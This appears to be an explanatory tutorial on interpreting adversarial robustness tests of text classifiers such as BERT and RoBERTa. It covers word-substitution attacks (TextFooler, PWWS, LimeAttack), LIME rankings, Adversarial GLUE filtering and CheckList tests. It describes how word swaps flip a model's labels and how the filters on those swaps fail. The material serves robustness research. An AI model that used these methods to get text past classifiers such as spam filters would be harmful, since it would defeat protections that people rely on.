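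### Checking a ranking

Splitting LIME's copies across several runs with different random seeds shows how much the ranking varies, without adding model calls. Five runs of 1,000 copies use as many calls as one run of 5,000, and averaging their coefficients gives nearly the same ranking. Each run is noisier than the average of all five, so the averaged ranking is more stable than the agreement between runs suggests.

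The tester can then measure how many of the top k words the runs share. Some overlap occurs by chance, especially in short texts. Two random orders of eight content words share 25% of their top two on average, while two random orders of 100 words share only 5% of their top five. An overlap of 80% is therefore stronger evidence of a stable ranking in a long review than in a short one. If the overlap is low, drawing more copies should raise it.

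A test report should give the surrogate's R² and its prediction for the original text alongside the ranking. In the "not good" example, R² is 0.74 even though the weight for "good" has the wrong sign for the phrase under test, and the surrogate predicts 0.25 where the model gives 0.10. R² can also be high by chance when there are few copies. An ordinary least-squares fit with 12 words and 18 copies would have an average R² of 0.71 even if the model's scores were noise. Testing the surrogate on copies held out of the fit avoids this problem.

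When scores are available, a tester can compare LIME's ranking with a deletion ranking, which takes one extra model call per word. Disagreements between the two suggest what to try next. If they give a word opposite signs, this suggests an interaction, so the tester should try changing the words involved both separately and together. If LIME gives two words high coefficients but deleting either one has no effect, as with "great" and "wonderful", either word alone may be enough to produce the score, so the test should change both at once. If the methods agree on the top words, the tester can start with those.

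A tester can check whether unnatural text affects the ranking by running LIME twice, once deleting words and once replacing them with mask tokens. If the top words differ more between these runs than between random seeds, the ranking depends on how LIME removes words. In that case, it's better to try a few natural replacements for each top word and rank the words by how much those replacements change the model's score.

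## What do the test results say about a model's robustness?

LIME estimates the effect of removing a word, but most tests replace the word instead, so a tester who follows an accurate LIME ranking can still choose the wrong words to change.

### Importance and vulnerability

A word is important if removing it changes the model's score a lot. It is vulnerable if some permitted replacement changes the score a lot. If f(x) is the model's score for the correct label on text x, then

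importance(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

vulnerability(w) = max [f(x) − f(x with r in place of w)]

where r runs over the replacements that pass the tester's filters. The table shows how far the two quantities can differ for an invented review, "a dull film that is not worth the ticket", which a model scores 0.93 for "negative".

| Word | Drop when removed | Permitted replacements | Largest drop when replaced |
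|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.45 | none | not testable |
| dull | 0.30 | boring, tedious | 0.02 |
| film | 0.01 | movie, picture | 0.48 |

A search limited to the two top-ranked words finds no replacement for "not", and replacing "boring" with "tedious" barely changes the score, so the model passes. The search never tests "film", although changing it to "picture" would lower the score to 0.45 and flip the label.

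Morris and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they attacked BERT with strict filters. One review advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and BERT correctly labelled it negative. When they changed "film" to "films", BERT labelled the review positive. They don't report how important "film" was to the model, but neither form of the word expresses an opinion.

If a text's top-ranked words have no permitted replacements, the model hasn't been tested on it, so testers should count that text separately rather than as a pass. If 20 of 100 texts are like this and the model fails on 30 of the others, its failure rate is 30 in 80, or 37.5%.

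### Does the altered text keep its label?

Changing the most important words is also the most likely way to change the correct answer. One positive film review said the filmmakers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling", "romantic" to "sappy" and "ride" to "motorbike". BERT then labelled the review negative, and many readers would do the same.

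Morris and colleagues asked people whether such changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28 and texts altered by the older genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). The strict filters that blocked most of TextFooler's successes on film reviews also raised its average rating there from 3.37 to 4.18. Many of the blocked successes were probably invalid, but not necessarily all, since strict filters also discard some good replacements.

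The wording of the question affects the ratings. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences "similar" just because they share most of their words. The human rating of 4.5 for LimeAttack came from a question about similarity, so it isn't comparable with TextFooler's 3.28. Neither rating measures the share of false failures, because a change can spoil the meaning without changing the label. For example, "surprisingly romantic motorbike" makes no sense but still sounds like praise. To measure false failures, a tester should ask people to label the altered texts without showing them the originals.

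In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked each word replacement in 4,140 news items altered to fool BERT. The alterations came from PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet. Only about 20% of the 26,600 replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense it had in the text. Another 75% were synonyms of a different sense, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". The average item had more than six replacements, about five of which had the wrong sense.

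That doesn't make 75% of the recorded failures false, because the labels were news topics and a badly chosen verb rarely changes a story's topic. Chiang and Lee also relied on a program to identify each word's sense and had no human judges, so some of the replacements they counted as wrong may be acceptable.

Their tests of the usual filters are more worrying for a tester who hopes to avoid human checks:

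- Sentence similarity. Replacing words with their antonyms left the similarity score about as high as replacing them with synonyms. With random common words it stayed roughly above 0.80, even after ten replacements, while many attacks accept anything above 0.85 or an even lower threshold.
- Word similarity. The filter separated synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but was not much better than chance at rejecting synonyms of the wrong sense. It also tended to rate other forms of the same word, such as a plural, above true synonyms. A stricter threshold therefore favours changes like "film" to "films".
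- Grammar. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool, the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues used, reported an average of one error.

### How Adversarial GLUE filtered its examples

Wang and colleagues combined automatic filters with human checks when they built Adversarial GLUE. They attacked three models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Texts with altered words then had to pass three filters:

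1. The altered text fools all three models.
2. No more than 15% of its words have changed.
3. Five trained annotators label it, at least four of them agree, and the majority label matches the original.

Few texts survived filtering. On SST-2 film reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.4% to 9.0%. On the inference task MNLI, its rate fell from 61.5% to 1.6%, while the rate for TextBugger, which Wang and colleagues used to produce misspellings, fell from 69.4% to 8.9%. The annotators also agreed with one another more often about TextBugger's texts, so misspellings seem safer when the label must stay the same.

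The paper's own breakdown doesn't support its abstract's claim that around 90% of the altered texts change the meaning or mislead people. The first two filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts before any annotator saw them. The annotators disagreed too much about 30% to 40% of the remainder and chose a different label for another 20% to 30%. So of every 100 altered texts, annotators saw 20 to 40 and rejected roughly 10 to 28.

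The annotators still rejected 50% to 70% of the texts they saw, but that probably overstates the problem for an attack on a single model. If a change really turns a positive review negative, all three models should change their answer, so the text passes the first filter. The filter removes errors peculiar to one model, so many valid failures never reach the annotators.

A tester with 30 recorded failures can apply the third filter by collecting 150 human labels. It helps to include some unaltered texts, because people disagree with the official labels on those too. In Zhu and colleagues' check of LimeAttack, people disagreed with the official label on almost a fifth of the original reviews.

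### Failures that the search cannot reach

Replacing top-ranked words doesn't change a text's structure, so it can't show how the model handles a different word order or an irrelevant addition. Swapping synonyms in a 20-word film review also can't show whether the model loses track of a fact in a long report or misreads complaints about a hospital, so testing for those errors requires long reports and hospital complaints.

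CheckList's invariance tests find some of the missing failures because their changes don't depend on the model being tested. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure when the model's prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. When they swapped neutral words such as "the" and "that" for other neutral words in airline tweets, five sentiment models failed on 9.4% to 16.2% of the tweets. TextFooler and LimeAttack would skip most of those words because both leave function words unchanged. Adding a random web address or user name caused failures on 7.4% to 24.8% of the tweets.

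CheckList also includes minimum functionality tests, which are simple examples with known answers. Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on BERT and RoBERTa models that detect duplicate questions with 91% accuracy. "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" have different meanings, but the models treated such pairs as duplicates in 97.4% and 100% of cases. Replacing "support" with a synonym would not expose this error, because it concerns who supports whom.

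A model can have such gaps even if it is highly accurate on ordinary text. BERT and RoBERTa sentiment models were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on film reviews containing negation. But on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%.

Irrelevant additions also caused errors on Adversarial GLUE. All ten models that Wang and colleagues tested were less accurate on texts with distracting additions than on TextFooler's word swaps. DeBERTa, for example, scored 47.2% on the additions and 65.1% on the swaps. The two averages cover slightly different tasks, and annotators did not filter the texts with additions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

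A model can also fail by ignoring a word it should use. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) looked for such words with input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word until any further removal would change the model's answer. They estimated importance from gradients, which selected the same words as measuring the effect of deleting each word in turn.

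Given a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. Feng and colleagues reduced the question to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Their reduced questions averaged 2.3 words. People's F1 score, which measures how much their answers overlap with the correct ones, was 80.6 on full questions and 31.7 on reduced ones.

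These models predate BERT, and they had to give some answer even to a meaningless question. High confidence on a question like "did" is therefore not an ordinary error, but the words that input reduction removes early are worth testing. In another passage, two American football teams practice at different universities, the Broncos at Stanford University and the Panthers at San Jose State. The model correctly answered "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", yet "Broncos" was ranked the least important word in the question, so a search that starts with the top-ranked words would reach it last, if at all.

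The natural test is to change "Broncos" to "Panthers" and see whether the answer changes to San Jose State. Feng and colleagues did not report this test, but CheckList includes this type of test, called a directional expectation test, in which the right answer should change in a known way. Ribeiro and colleagues changed a name in only one of two duplicate questions, so the questions were no longer duplicates. BERT still classified them as duplicates in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%.

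### Reading a failure rate

Suppose a tester takes 100 texts that a model labels correctly. The model fails on 30 when the search changes top-ranked words, and on 12 when it changes random words with the same rules and effort. (The figures in this example are invented. The gap in the LimeAttack experiment on film reviews was about nine points.)

The gap of 18 points shows that the ranking helped to find failures. It is unlikely to be luck, because two equally good ways of choosing words would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, even if no text failed in both versions. But the gap measures how well the ranking finds failures more than how robust the model is. If random changes had caused 28 failures instead of 12, the gap would be two points, even though the model would be more fragile.

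The tester should check the labels before interpreting the gap, because false failures are more likely when the top-ranked words are changed. If people find that the correct label has changed in nine of the 30 failures and one of the 12, the counts fall to 21 and 11, and the gap falls to ten points. If no text failed in both versions, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time.

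The search tries many changes to each text and stops when one works, so the 30% doesn't estimate how often the model would make errors in use. Suppose the rules allow 60 altered versions of each of the 100 texts. Two versions of each of the 30 failing texts flip the label, and no version of the other 70 texts does. Then 60 of the 6,000 versions cause an error, so a user who wrote one of them at random would see an error 1% of the time. The 12% from random words isn't an error rate either, because that search also tries several replacements and keeps the most damaging one.

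The model's failure rate in use could also be higher than 30%, because the test excluded every text that the model got wrong before any change, and users may write about subjects that the 100 texts don't cover. The 30% figure is most relevant when someone is trying to fool the model, such as a spammer who can query a filter repeatedly. Even then, the spammer may have more queries than the tester allowed, or may not care whether the text stays grammatical.

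The 70 passes are weak evidence of robustness, because a wider search might find failures in those texts too. Yoo and colleagues ran a ranked search and a wider, population-based search on Yelp reviews. If both searches covered the same texts, the wider one found failures in at least a fifth of the texts that passed the ranked search. Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar point about three commercial models that passed simple fairness tests, writing that the results show only that the models are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

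Random sampling lets a tester say more exactly what a pass means. If the tester draws 300 permitted versions at random and none flips the label, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all permitted versions do. This calculation doesn't apply to a ranked search, because the search doesn't choose versions at random. The 1% figure also doesn't measure how likely someone is to find a rare version that flips the label by searching for it.

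### Comparing models

Testing each model on words from its own explanations can make a model look more robust because LIME explains it badly. Suppose models A and B can each be made to fail by replacing one word in 40 of 100 texts. LIME ranks that word near the top in 30 of A's 40 texts and 16 of B's, so the test records 30 failures for A and 16 for B. B looks almost twice as robust, although the two models are equally vulnerable.

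In *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning*, Devabhakthini, Parida and colleagues (2023) used LIME to explain how BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained language model, classified one positive film review. "Clever" supported the positive label in all three, but the weights of the words differed widely between models. After an attack, BERT gave the negative label a probability of 96% and RoBERTa 61%, and the researchers concluded that the attack had affected BERT most. A single sentence can't support a comparison of models, however, and their tables give two different figures for XLNet, 68% and 89%. The percentages may also come from different texts, because such attacks usually alter the sentence differently for each model.

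Running every model on every set of altered texts makes the comparison fairer. The tester saves the last version that the search produced for each text, whether or not it flipped the label, and gives it to the other model too. For A and B, the invented results might look like this:

| Altered texts made by attacking | A's failures | B's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 9 |
| Model B | 14 | 16 |

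Each search kept the changes that hurt the model it was attacking, so a model's failure count is inflated on texts made by attacking it. On texts made by attacking the other model, A fails 14 times and B fails 9 times. B still does better, but a difference of five texts in 100 could easily be chance. Texts made by attacking a third model would be a common test for A and B, because neither would have been used to choose the changes.

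A fixed test set such as Adversarial GLUE gives every model the same texts, and annotators need to check the labels only once. Wang and colleagues keep most of the set private and run submitted models on it themselves, so developers can't train on the answers.

The drawback of a fixed set is that it targets the weaknesses of the models used to build it. Adversarial GLUE's word-level texts had to fool BERT and RoBERTa to be included, which puts newly trained copies of those models at a disadvantage. BERT averaged 33.7% on the whole set and DeBERTa 60.9%, but part of that gap may reflect how Wang and colleagues chose the texts. Their selection can't explain every result, since ELECTRA wasn't used in it and still scored 41.7%, below RoBERTa's 50.2%. A future model could also score well just because it has different weaknesses, which only a new search would find.

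Agreement between several attacks is better evidence of robustness than any one failure rate. Zhu and colleagues ran five label-only attacks on an ordinary BERT model for natural language inference and on two versions trained to resist attacks, one with A2T and one with ASCC. LimeAttack succeeded on 29.1% of texts against the ordinary model, 24.5% against the A2T version and 15.8% against the ASCC version. The other four attacks put the three models in the same order, so the order doesn't depend on LIME's ranking. But all five attacks took their synonyms from the same word vectors, so their agreement isn't evidence about robustness to misspellings or distracting additions.
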